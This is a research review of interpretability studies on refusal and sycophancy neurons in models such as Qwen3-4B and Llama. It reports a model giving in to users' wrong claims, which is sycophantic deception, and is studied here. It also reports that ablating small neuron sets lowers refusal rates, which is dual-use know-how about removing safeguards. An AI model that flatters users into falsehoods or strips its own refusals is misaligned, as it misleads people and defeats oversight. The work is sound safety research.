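Although the two codes agree, the group sizes changed when letters replaced "Yes" and "No". Of 1,200 wrong options on MMLU, OLMo-3-7B confidently endorsed 128 with the words and 857 with the letters. Qwen2.5-7B went from 189 to 32. Some of OLMo's rise may come from more answers passing the confidence filter, but that would not explain Qwen's fall. The new prompt also asks the model to "evaluate" the answer instead of asking what it believes. Reversing the letters cancels a preference for X over Y, but it does not make an X/Y question equivalent to a yes-or-no question.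 Refusal researchers who add letter codes should therefore compare refusal rates between the two formats first, since a neuron's effects may differ only because the model is making different decisions.

Lu reversed the labels only when testing, after finding the directions from judgements given as "Yes" and "No". This control therefore shows that the result holds when the test labels are reversed, but it doesn't test whether a search with reversed labels would find the same direction.

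### How neuron searches deal with letters and lucky guesses

Two studies partly reverse the labels when selecting neurons. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that help a model choose a true answer over a false one. They gave six models two-option questions from TruthfulQA and put the options in random order, so the true answer was sometimes A and sometimes B. For each letter, they added the probabilities of the upper-case and lower-case forms, because the models often swapped the two cases.

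They scored neurons with integrated gradients, which estimate how the output changes as a neuron's activation goes from a baseline to its actual value. A neuron's score was its effect on the probability of the right letter minus its effect on the probability of the wrong one. Putting the answers in random order keeps neurons tied to a single letter from scoring highly overall. A neuron that always promotes "A" gets a positive score when A is right and a negative score when B is right, and these scores roughly cancel over many questions.

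They also selected neurons on one half of the questions and ran the statistical tests on the other half, with a correction for the number of tests. A refusal study would need the same precautions, because about 17,500 of the 350,208 neurons in a model such as Qwen3-4B would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

To check the selected neurons, the researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy again.

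| Model | Neurons set to zero | TruthfulQA, before and after (%) | TriviaQA, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67, 58.59 | 63.51, 62.90 | 62.10, 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55, 49.90 | 58.60, 55.16 | 51.87, 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76, 49.38 | 60.07, 59.46 | 50.81, 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15, 43.31 | 70.15, 62.41 | 61.29, 53.85 |
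| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06, 50.04 | 63.39, 52.09 | 45.21, 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89, 49.35 | 59.09, 49.88 | 58.68, 55.73 |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than a point in every model, so the selected neurons do matter for the task. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode truthfulness in general, because zeroing them also lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks in nearly every case.

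Random order cannot exclude another explanation, which is that some neurons may help the model find the letter of its chosen option, whatever the option says. Such a neuron supports the right letter in both orders, so it keeps a high score. Removing it would lower accuracy on any test with lettered options, including all three benchmarks.

The figures give this explanation some support. On TruthfulQA, four of the six models ended within a point of 50%, the score a model would get by guessing or always giving the same letter. In Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B, accuracy on the two-option TriviaQA questions also fell to about 50%, but accuracy on the four-option MMLU questions hardly changed, although a neuron for truth ought to affect both. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 43.31% is evidence against the explanation, because a model that had only lost the ability to use the letters would not choose the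 false answer more often than the true one. However, replies other than A or B might also have lowered that score. A simple control would be to ask which lettered option is the word "table" and see whether the same neurons matter.

Lucky guesses are a separate problem. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, reasoning that a wrong answer shows a lack of relevant knowledge. But with two options, a random guess is right half the time. If Llama-3.2-3B either knew the answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of 55.55% would mean that it knew about 11% of the answers and guessed about four fifths of those it got right. Real errors on TruthfulQA are less random, because the false options are popular misconceptions, but one correct answer is still weak evidence that the model had the knowledge whose neurons the researchers wanted to find.

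Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, address this by shuffling the options of each question three times and adding up a neuron's scores over the three versions. They count a question as understood only if the model answers at least two versions correctly. With four options, independent guesses would meet this standard about 16% of the time, compared with 25% if each question were asked once. However, they apply this rule only when evaluating the model. When selecting neurons, they guard against lucky guesses only by adding up the scores.

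Their score uses the probability of the right letter among the four permitted letters, so a neuron that raises all four equally gets no credit. They call neurons "good" if they help with a task and "bad" if they hinder it, and discard any neuron that is good on one example and bad on another. This probably removes many neurons tied to one letter. The search cannot balance the letters within a question, because three versions of a question can make at most three of the four letters correct. It also used only five questions per task.

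The four tasks were recognising names, splitting sentences into phrases, classifying sentiment and commonsense reasoning. The tests used three older models from the Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 families. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, silencing good neurons and doubling the activation of bad ones lowered accuracy by 35.2 to 66.9% of its original value. On three of the four tasks, accuracy fell to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

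Intervening on 100 neurons that appeared on the lists for more than one task lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on every task, by 32.0 to 47.3% of its original value. Li, Pang and colleagues attribute this to abilities that the tasks share. But the tasks also share a format, with four lettered options and an instruction to reply with a letter, and intervening on neurons that serve this format would produce the same result. Shuffling the options cannot separate these explanations because every version still requires a letter as the answer.

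The factorial design for refusal avoids this particular gap. A neuron that helps the model apply an answer code should be about equally active in all four combinations, so its behaviour effect and token effect should both be close to zero. The two neuron searches have no equivalent comparison, because they score neurons only on prompts where the model chooses a letter, and they credit a neuron for the correct letter.

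### What a reversed question changes besides the answer

The simplest way to reverse the labels is to add "not" to the question, but Zhou and colleagues' results on negated sentences are a reason to avoid this. The question can use "decline" instead, though that word is also negative in meaning, and a model may still mistake which answer indicates refusal.

Suppose that on a fraction $e$ of the "decline" prompts the model answers as if the question were "Will you help?", and the researcher files every prompt under the answer they expected. If a neuron's activation depends only on the decision and the answer word, the measured effects become

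$$B' = B + eT, \qquad T' = (1-e)\,T$$

Errors therefore move part of the token effect into the measured behaviour effect, and if the model misreads every prompt, the result is the same as in the ordinary probe. If the model misreads one prompt in five, neuron P's measured behaviour effect rises from 0.1 to 0.46 and Q's from 1.3 to 1.32. P would overtake Q only if the model misread more than 70% of the prompts. Moderate error rates are tolerable when the neurons differ this much, but they are a bigger problem for a neuron with a very large token effect.

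Grouping prompts by the answer the model gave avoids the mixing, but it leaves fewer prompts in refuse/Yes and comply/No, the two combinations that an ordinary probe lacks. The prompts left in those groups may also be unusual. For example, if the model answers correctly only when a request is blatantly harmful, the refuse/Yes prompts will be more harmful on average than the refuse/No prompts.

"Decline" also changes the prompt. A neuron that responds to the word itself will be more active in both refuse/Yes and comply/No. If the increase is the same in both, it cancels out of the behaviour effect and the token effect, and appears only in the interaction. The interaction therefore has no clear interpretation. It equals the average under "Will you help?" minus the average under "Will you decline?", so it may reflect only the wording.

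An unequal increase does not cancel. If "decline" makes the model more inclined to refuse, or affects a neuron only when the request is harmful, the extra activation in refuse/Yes adds half its size to the behaviour effect and subtracts the same amount from the token effect. Testing several pairs of questions would reveal this. For example, "Will you go ahead?" and "Will you turn this down?" also reverse the answer but use different words. A refusal neuron should have a similar behaviour effect with each pair.

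Letter codes keep the question constant but give the model one more instruction to follow. Lu's models handled swapped letters when judging answers, but small models may do worse when the request itself is distracting. As with "decline", the researcher can check this before looking at any neuron by comparing the answers under both codes with the model's free-text behaviour.

Reversing the labels does not separate refusing from recognising harm, so Q could still be a harm detector. To rule that out, the researcher also needs harmless requests that the model refuses or harmful ones that it answers, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues.

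### Candidates for the test on refusal

None of these three studies concerns refusal, but a researcher could try the design on known refusal neurons. Liu ranks neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by how much their average activation changes between matched harmful and harmless prompts. Six neurons that can change refusal in free text all ranked in the top fifty of the 301,056 neurons in the layers searched. Five of the six were bound to rank high, because Liu had found them with the same kind of comparison.

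The top-ranked neuron could not control refusal, because the text broke down before the behaviour changed. Liu examined 18 further candidates and rejected them all. For 13, the output collapsed too early or the effect had the wrong sign. The other five stopped the model from refusing, but its replies contained nothing a person could act on. Neurons that do not control refusal therefore often respond strongly to harmful prompts. The screen only compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it cannot show what those neurons respond to.

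The reversed questions would add that information with little extra compute. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the six combinations of question and code in the table above require 1,200 forward passes and no gradients. Liu announces a companion paper that extends the screen to thousands of neurons, and a search of that size could include the extra prompts.

The six known neurons would also help check whether the yes-or-no format engages refusal. They affect refusal when the model writes freely, so they should have a clear behaviour effect if the same mechanism is active when the model is limited to a one-word answer. If they had almost no behaviour effect while the model still answered correctly under both wordings, the most likely reason would be that the format does not engage refusal.

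## A yes-or-no case: neurons linked to accepting false premises

Liu and colleagues ran a yes-or-no probe of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. One prompt is "The capital of France is London, right?" The researchers call the gap between "No" and "Yes" the agreement gap, although a higher value means more disagreement.

To score the neurons, they pair each prompt with a version whose premise is correct. In this example, the correct version would name Paris, and the right answer would change from "No" to "Yes". The false premise, the model's judgement that it is false and the word "No" therefore occur together, much as harm, refusal and "No" do in a yes-or-no probe of refusal.

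In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 neurons for this gap are in layers 20 to 35, whereas the refusal neurons are concentrated in layers 29 to 35. In the main results, removing these 50 neurons reduces the gap by 80%. In an appendix, the same 80% drop comes from removing 200 neurons, so the effect of removing 50 may be smaller. The baseline is also unclear, because the unmodified model corrects all 16 false premises in the appendix but only 9 of 16 in another experiment. A smaller gap does not always change the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell by 30%, but the model still corrected all 16 false premises.

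### What the overlap control can exclude

Replacing a false premise with a true one changes the facts and removes the social pressure to agree with something false. To find out which of these the neurons respond to, Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt change. Each produced a list that shared 30 to 35 of 50 neurons with the known sycophancy neurons. They conclude that the neurons respond to both factors and belong to a "fact-verification-under-pressure circuit".

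Two random sets of 50 neurons from this model would share 0.007 neurons on average, so the overlap is far above chance. The ranking therefore does not depend on one way of writing the prompts. But if all three changes used the same answer words, the overlap cannot rule out an answer-word account. Each neuron's coupling would then be identical in all three rankings, and a neuron that promotes "No" would respond to all three changes, so the answer-word account also predicts a high overlap.

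The paper does not describe the three changes to the sycophancy prompts. It refers readers to Appendix E, but the table there covers only the refusal probe. Since the paper defines the agreement gap only with "No" and "Yes", the answer words were probably the same throughout. A more useful comparison would keep the false premise but change which answer word accepts it, for example by asking "Is it a mistake to say that the capital of France is London?"

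Liu and colleagues also find a cosine of 0.28 to 0.53 between the answer directions for sycophancy and refusal in nine models. They attribute this similarity to the way companies train chat models. However, both directions depend only on the vectors of the chosen words, and the paper's examples of compliance openings include "Yes". If "Yes" is in both formulas, that alone makes the directions somewhat similar. With three refusal words, three compliance words and word vectors of equal length at right angles, the shared "Yes" gives a cosine of 0.29.

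### Removing and doubling neurons in a smaller model

The most striking results come from Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers and about 147,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues removed the top neurons one at a time and counted how many of 16 false premises the model still corrected. It corrected 14 before any were removed, 13 after the first removal, 9 after the second and 4 after the fifth. The count then stayed at 4 through the tenth removal.

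The first neuron is in the last layer, so it can only act on the output words. The second and fifth neurons, which made the most difference, are in layers 18 and 14, so they may contribute to a judgement as well as to the choice of answer word.

The researchers describe the circuit as cooperative because removing both neurons changed five answers, while removing only the first changed one and removing only the second changed two. The same pattern could appear if the two neurons' effects just add together. Suppose the gap for a prompt is 3 and each neuron contributes 2. Removing either one leaves a gap of 1 and the answer "No", while removing both leaves a gap of −1 and the answer "Yes".

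They repeated the experiment five times with random subsets of eight prompts. The average number of corrections was 5.6 before any removal, 1.8 without the top two neurons and zero without the top five. Corrections fell as they did in the full set, but the average of 5.6 is impossible if the model corrects 14 of the 16 premises, because any eight of them must then include at least six corrections.

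The effect was larger with more prompts. On 200 false premises from TruthfulQA, removing ten neurons reduced corrections from 51.5% to zero, while doubling the activations of ten neurons raised them from 52% to 88%. In Qwen3-4B, doubling the activations of ten neurons raised corrections from 49% to 63% on the same prompts and from 44% to 72% on 50 others. Multiplying activations by five made the text less coherent.

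Liu and colleagues also tested the smaller model in multi-turn conversations. After the model answered a factual question correctly, the user replied "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong answer. The unmodified model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). After the researchers removed 20 neurons, it never gave in, although with so few questions the true rate could be as high as 10%.

The paper acknowledges that removing the same neurons also suppresses the model's corrections when a user states a falsehood in a single question. Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, a summary from the company where the researchers work, leaves out this effect and mentions only that 20 neurons were enough to stop the model from falsely agreeing with users over several turns.

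### An accidental reversal of the answer word

The conversations are the most informative part of the study because they happen to reverse which word goes with rejecting a false claim. The rejection begins with "No" when the model answers a single question, but it can begin with "Yes" when the user has asked "Are you sure?" In the paper's example, the model correctly says that humans have 46 chromosomes, and the user suggests 48. The unmodified model apologises and changes its answer to 48, while the model without the 20 neurons begins "Yes, I am absolutely sure" and repeats 46.

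Removing the neurons made the model give in less often. If they checked the user's claim against the facts, removing them should have made it give in more often, so the result counts against the fact-checking circuit that Liu and colleagues inferred from the overlaps. To reconcile the results, they propose that the neurons make the model second-guess when someone has stated a falsehood. This leads the model to correct the user in a single question, but to give in after it has already answered correctly.

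A general preference for "No" over "Yes" could also explain the result, and other studies make such a preference plausible. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate response bias on yes-or-no datasets in every model tested. Braun found that a shift towards "no" raised accuracy on a task where the model had often said "yes" wrongly, and lowered it on a task where such errors were rare.

| Intervention and test | Result in Qwen3.5-2B | Fact-checking predicts | Second-guessing predicts | Preference for "No" predicts |
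|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neurons; user states a falsehood | Corrections fall from 51.5% to 0% | Fewer corrections | Fewer corrections | Fewer corrections |
| Double neurons; user states a falsehood | Corrections rise from 52% to 88% | More corrections | More corrections | More corrections |
| Remove neurons; "Are you sure?" after a right answer | Giving in falls from 36.7% to 0% | More giving in | Less giving in | Less giving in |
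| Double neurons; user states a truth | Not reported | Little change | Little change | More wrong "No" answers |
| Remove neurons; right correction is "Yes" in a single question | Not reported | Fewer corrections | Fewer corrections | No loss of corrections |

The conversations are a weak point for the answer-word account. The unmodified model's apology begins "You are absolutely right to question that", so lowering the score of "No" would not have changed it. For the account to hold, the removed neurons must also have been lowering the score of "Yes". That is possible, because a neuron can score high on this gap either by lowering "Yes" or by raising "No".

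The results for Qwen3-4B are harder to explain as a switch between answer words. Removing 50 neurons lowered its rate of giving in from 60% to 16.7%, but it hedged with phrases such as "I understand your confusion, but..." and never produced the smaller model's blunt "Yes, I am sure". These replies begin with neither answer word, which is the study's best evidence that the neurons affect more than the choice between the two.

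### True premises

The test in the table's fourth row is the easiest to run. All 200 TruthfulQA prompts contain a false premise, so a model that said "No" to everything would score 100%. Whether the rise to 88% is an improvement depends on how often the modified model rejects true statements, which neither the paper nor its appendices report. The researchers already had prompts to measure this, since they had paired every false premise with a correct one to find the neurons.

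TruthfulQA is a poor benchmark for this purpose even in its standard form. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the benchmark's answers, such as length and the number of negations. It distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Their companion web page, *judging by the cover*, reports that 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones open with a negation. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often appropriate because the questions concern misconceptions. A model can therefore score higher just by saying "No" more often.

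The missing test mattered in a study of another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave the model both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", and asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation. He then added a direction computed from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing states. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%. Agreement with established facts also fell, by 14.3% from a baseline of 95.7%. Testing only false statements would have missed the second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

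Buchan argues that a uniform push towards disagreement cannot explain such different drops from similar baselines, but it may be able to. When a model agrees almost every time, its agreement rate reveals little about how strongly it prefers "Yes" to "No". The model may prefer "Yes" by a much larger margin for the shape of the Earth than for cats being better than dogs, in which case the same push would change far fewer answers about the Earth.

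Unrelated questions can also test for a general push towards one answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything. To check that the injections did not simply make it say "yes", they repeated them with unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. An equivalent test for the sycophancy neurons would double them, ask the model unrelated questions whose answer is "Yes", and check whether it says "No" more often.

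### Corrections that begin with "Yes"

The appendices contain no single-turn question for which "Yes" is the answer that corrects the false claim. "Are you sure?" comes close, but it follows an earlier answer and challenges it. A question such as "Is it a mistake to say that the capital of France is London?" would avoid both complications and separate a preference for "No" from both of the other accounts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses a similar control. It repeats one of its tests with the options in reverse order to separate sycophancy from a tendency to answer "Agree".

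A forced-choice probe can find a mixture of the behaviour and the answer word. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) computed a direction from "Yes" and "No" verdicts on whether an answer was correct. Adding this direction to the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model raised the logit of the word for "correct", relative to the word for "incorrect", by 2.39 per unit. The effect was 1.30 when the answers were the letters A and B, and 0.46 when the letters were swapped. These two effects average 0.88, so if logits are comparable between formats, a little over a third of the original effect carried over to arbitrary letters.

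The mixture also depended on depth. Halfway through the model, the two letter codes gave similar effects (0.61 and 0.49). Nine tenths of the way through, the effect under the swapped code was slightly negative. The sycophancy neurons in Qwen3-4B extend from just past the middle to the last layer, so the earlier ones may represent a judgement while the later ones mostly promote a word. Testing all 50 together would hide such a difference.

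### Reading the whole answer

Free text is the one check the paper partly includes. When Liu and colleagues removed ten neurons from the smaller model and asked whether the capital of France was London, it answered "Yes, that is correct", but then placed London in the United Kingdom and named Paris as the capital of France. Removing the neurons changed how the reply began, but the model could still recall and state the correct fact without them.

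The paper does not define what counts as a correction. If the researchers judged by the first word, this reply counts as a failure, and the fall to zero on TruthfulQA may partly reflect similar replies. The evidence for the doubled neurons is slightly better, because sycophantic replies fell from 16 to 1 in 50 generated samples, but these samples also came from false premises.

The model was also right at the start of all 30 conversations, so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also tests questions that a model first gets wrong, with the user supplying the right answer. In its tests, interventions that made models yield less to users also made them yield less to outside sources that the prompt described as reliable, with correlations of 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open-weight ones. The smaller Qwen model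 may likewise insist that it is "absolutely sure" when it is wrong.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) avoids several of these problems. Users made true or false claims, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the model gave its own answer to the sum instead of "Yes" or "No". The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim. They computed separate directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adding the direction for false claims changed the rate of false agreement by 10.4 percentage points on average across layers. The larger of the changes in true agreement and praise averaged 1.5 points. Closely related models can therefore represent sycophantic agreement separately from agreement in general, but nobody appears to have tested whether the 50 neurons contribute to that representation.

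## Switching off high-scoring neurons and reading the free text

Switching off the high-scoring neurons gives stronger evidence than the score, but what it shows about refusal depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. A fall in the logit gap proves little, because the neurons were chosen for writing to that gap. Switching them off will almost certainly lower it, even if they only promote an answer word. Freely written replies are a better test because the way the neurons were chosen does not determine how those replies will turn out.

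### What ablation, patching and random controls can show

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing models' internals, describes ablation as a test of necessity. If setting a component's output to zero weakens a behaviour, the model needed that component for it. If nothing changes, the conclusion is less clear, because other components may do the same job. Zeroing can also produce internal states that never occurred in training, so the disturbance itself may cause some of the damage.

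Patching tests whether a component is sufficient. If the copied activations make the model refuse a harmless request, they were enough to cause a refusal, but only with the rest of the model running normally. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly warns that recovering an answer by patching attention heads does not prove that those heads could produce it by themselves.

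Random controls help separate a component's own effect from the general disturbance of removing components. The researcher removes the same number of randomly chosen components, ideally from the same layers, and compares the results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares five selected heads with 1,000 random sets. On new examples, the selected heads had a much larger effect than the random ones (p = 0.001), including random heads from the same layers. When the researchers subtracted each set's effect on a control task from its effect on the target task, the advantage over random heads was uncertain (p = 0.078). The selected heads clearly mattered to the model, but perhaps not specifically for the target task.

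A refusal probe needs both kinds of control. A neuron that promotes "No" will affect the answer more than a random neuron in any yes-or-no task, so having a larger effect than random neurons does not show that it is involved in refusal.

### Why the logit gap almost has to fall

The formula for the score shows why. As before, $c_n$ is the neuron's coupling to the gap. Let $a_n$ be its activation on a harmful request and $a'_n$ its activation on the comparison prompt, so that its score is $I_n = c_n(a_n - a'_n)$. Zeroing the neuron removes its direct contribution to the gap on the harmful request, which is $c_n a_n$. For a whole set of neurons, the direct fall in the gap is

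$$\sum_n c_n a_n = \sum_n I_n + \sum_n c_n a'_n$$

The first sum on the right adds up the scores that put the neurons on the list. The second adds up their contributions on the comparison prompt. If the neurons are inactive there, the second sum is close to zero and the fall is about equal to the sum of the scores. Suppose the gap is 10 and three neurons contribute 3, 2 and 1 on the harmful request and nothing on the harmless one. Removing them lowers the gap to 4, a fall of 60%, even if all three only promote the word "No".

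The fall is not quite guaranteed, because later layers can amplify or dampen it and neurons whose scores have opposite signs can cancel each other. In Qwen3-4B, though, the scores of the top twenty refusal neurons all have the same sign.

When Liu and colleagues zeroed the top 50 neurons in that model, the refusal gap fell by 64% on the 16 harmful prompts they had used to find them. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by +0.2%, and zeroing 50 from early layers changed it by −0.7%. On 200 held-out prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the gap fell by 56.6% (95% interval 52.8 to 60.4%). The held-out result shows that the neurons' effect extends beyond the original 16 prompts, but it does not connect them to refusal, because the gap still compares only the scores of the chosen opening words.

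Random neurons are a weak control here. Most of them presumably write very little along the answer direction, so removing 50 should barely change the gap, whatever the selected neurons do. A stronger control would use neurons that contribute just as much to the gap but that the researcher selected on harmless prompts, such as requests for an opinion where the model begins with "I". If removing those neurons also changed how refusals begin, the effect would be on the opening word rather than on refusal itself.

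The patching results have the same weakness. Copying the 50 activations from harmful to harmless prompts accounted for 89.5% of the difference in the gap, and restoring them on scrambled prompts recovered 107.7% of the original gap. Liu and colleagues also report that patching made the model refuse all six harmless prompts they tested. This would be better evidence if the model wrote out full refusals, but the researchers do not show the replies or say whether they counted refusals from the text or from the gap.

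The size of the fall in the gap also does not reliably predict how the text changes. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons lowered the gap by 49.2% in one experiment and changed the reply to 12 of 14 prompts that the model had refused. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the same number lowered the gap by 47% but changed only 5 of 12 replies. The samples are small, but a measure of refusal should not give nearly the same value for such different outcomes. The fall also varies widely within one model. Removing ten neurons from Qwen3-4B lowered the gap by 56.2% in a comparison of scoring methods but by only 1.8% on HarmBench.

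### What Qwen3-4B wrote without the 50 neurons

Liu and colleagues also set the 50 neurons to zero and let the model reply freely to 520 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful prompts. The format of the reply changed for 80% of the prompts, but they classed only three replies as harmful compliance. They conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses.

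The most common change, in 296 replies, was from a formulaic refusal to a warning. Asked for a hacking tutorial, the unmodified model began "I'm unable to assist with that request" and then called hacking illegal and unethical. With the neurons switched off, the model left out the opening sentence and began with the warning, but still gave no tutorial. We would expect this if the neurons favour a refusal opening such as "I", since removing them would delete the opening and leave the rest of the reply much the same. The model still gave warnings with 500 neurons removed, so the warnings must depend on something else in the model.

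The conclusion fits these 296 replies well, but it is less secure for another 96 that the researchers classed as unclear. In both published examples of this class, the unmodified model refused to write a text, while the modified model wrote a title and the first lines. One of the texts was an article presenting climate change as a myth. Some replies of this kind later turn away from the request, but the researchers do not report how many. If all 96 were compliant, the total would be 99 compliant replies out of 520, or 19%. The neurons may therefore affect whether the model refuses some requests, as well as how it refuses.

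Another table in the paper seems to contradict the conclusion. It lists 12 of 14 prompts as flipping from refusal to compliance in Qwen3-4B. Both tables cover the same number of neurons in the same model.

| What Liu and colleagues measured after removing 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap, main test | 16 used to find the neurons | Down 64% |
| Logit gap, experiment that counted flips | The same 16 | Down 49.2% |
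| Logit gap, held-out test | 200 from HarmBench | Down 56.6% |
| Flips from refusal to compliance, in replies of up to 60 tokens | 14 that the model had refused | 12 |
| Change of response format | 520 from AdvBench | 80% |
| Replies classed as harmful compliance | 520 from AdvBench | 3 |

The rates of 12 in 14 and 3 in 520 cannot both measure compliance in the same sense. The first count probably includes any reply without a formulaic refusal. On AdvBench, the warnings, the unclear replies and the three compliant ones add up to 395, or 76%, which is close to 12 in 14 given how small the sample of 14 is. If so, the flips would mean that the model stopped opening its replies with a refusal, and "compliance" would be the wrong word for them. This is an inference, because the paper does not define the term for this table.

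The categories for the 520 replies are not reliable either. The paper defines them briefly but does not state who or what sorted the replies. It reports that removing the neurons strengthened the refusal on seven prompts about suicide, because the model's wording changed from "I am unable to provide information" to "I cannot provide information". The researchers had classed the first wording as unclear and the second as a refusal, although they mean the same thing, so the sorting seems to depend on particular phrases. The published example of a reply classed as compliance describes the requested software as illegal and unethical.

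An appendix uses "compliance" in a similarly puzzling way when it tests separate sets of neurons for four successive tokens of a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the sets produced compliance on 14 of 16 prompts, but removing all four produced it on only one. In the Qwen model, removing all four produced it on 15 of 16. If the sets were parts of a refusal mechanism, removing more of them should not bring refusals back. The larger removal may have damaged Llama's text so that it no longer counted as compliance, but the paper does not explain the Llama result.

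Researchers could settle most of this by having judges read every reply in full without knowing which ones came from the modified model. The judges would record separately whether each reply opens with a refusal, whether it declines the request anywhere, and whether it supplies what the user asked for. The available evidence suggests that the 50 neurons mainly affect whether a reply opens with a refusal, with some effect on what follows in a minority of replies.

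### High-scoring neurons that change nothing

Besides refusal and sycophancy, Liu and colleagues probed six other behaviours in Qwen3-4B: the choice between English and Chinese, recall of facts, step-by-step reasoning, recognition of maths problems, tool calls and writing code. For each of the six, the method listed 50 high-scoring neurons, and removing them had no effect. Stronger interventions on three of these behaviours also had little or no effect. Removing 200 language neurons produced no Chinese in replies to English prompts, removing 200 neurons for factual recall reduced the number of correct answers by at most one out of 16, and amplifying the maths neurons changed nothing.

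Liu and colleagues call these readout neurons and explain that they react strongly to the change of prompt but have very little coupling to the output, while most of the effect comes from attention. This may be right, but it means that the ranking included neurons with almost no coupling, even though the score multiplies by the coupling to exclude them. One reason is that a ranking always has a top 50, even when none of the neurons contributes much.

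Another possible reason follows from the equation for the fall in the gap. A neuron that is active only on the comparison prompt can have a high score but contributes nothing on the prompt where the researcher switches it off. For example, a neuron that is active only when the user writes in Chinese would score high in a comparison of English and Chinese prompts, but switching it off could not affect the response to an English one. The effect may also be zero because other neurons can do the same job. A zero effect therefore does not prove that a neuron plays no part in a behaviour.

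In the study of SmolLM3-3B, a different small model, 26 neurons were on at least two of the lists for sycophancy, tool use and code, and seven were on all three. Removing all 26 had no effect on any of the three behaviours, so appearing on several lists is no better evidence that a neuron affects behaviour than a high score on one.

Six of the eight behaviours yielded high-scoring neurons that had no measurable effect, which is a reason to insist on the free-text test for a yes-or-no probe of refusal. The Qwen refusal neurons are an intermediate case. Removing them changes the wording of most replies, but judged by harmful compliance, they look much like readout neurons.

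### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Herring and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a small set of neurons can affect refusal. They rank neurons without using any answer words, so the ranking method does not guarantee that switching off the selected neurons will reduce refusals. They set the selected 0.1% of neurons to zero in eight instruction-tuned models and their base models, then counted refusals in free replies to 100 harmful prompts.

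| Model family and size | Instruction-tuned: refusals before and after (%) | Base: refusals before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 90, 34 | 2.0, 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84, 47 | 4.0, 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 90, 34 | 4.0, 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 86, 18 | 12.1, 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 93, 12 | 5.1, 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 90, 58 | 14.1, 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 87, 2 | 20.2, 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 78, 8 | 35.4, 21.2 |

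The refusal rate fell by more than half in six of the eight instruction-tuned models. The models kept their general ability, with accuracy on the MMLU exam questions staying within a point of its original level on average. The replies were no more repetitive than before, so the drop in refusals is not a side effect of broken text.

Herring and colleagues take the contrast with the base models as evidence that training turns an existing ability to tell harmful from harmless text into a gate for refusal. The ablation figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because most base models hardly refused anything before ablation and their refusal rates had little room to fall. The effect was not clearly absent where base models did refuse. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model's refusal rate fell from 35.4% to 21.2%, a relative fall of 40%, compared with 36% for the instruction-tuned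 3-billion version.

Amplification is a better test, because a model that rarely refuses could refuse much more often. According to Herring and colleagues, amplifying the neurons in base models changed the content of replies but never led to refusal. However, the paper's examples all come from one prompt about picking a lock, and the paper gives no refusal rates for amplification in base models.

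The lists of neurons in base and instruction-tuned models also differed. Of the top 200 refusal neurons, only 17 were the same in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Training seems to have changed what activates these neurons but not their output directions. When Liu and colleagues compared the weights of the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, all the changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks, and none were in the 50 refusal neurons they had identified. Neurons that write common opening words would fit this pattern well, because a base model also has to write "I".

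Herring and colleagues' refusal rates also call for caution, because they come from a keyword classifier that may treat a moral warning as a non-refusal. A language model also graded the replies using StrongREJECT, a rubric that runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. For the Llama models, these scores rose by an average of 6%, while refusal rates fell by an average of 54 percentage points. For the Qwen models, the average changes were 31% and 67 percentage points. Many of the Llama replies must have lost their refusal phrases without becoming much more harmful, as in Qwen3-4B.

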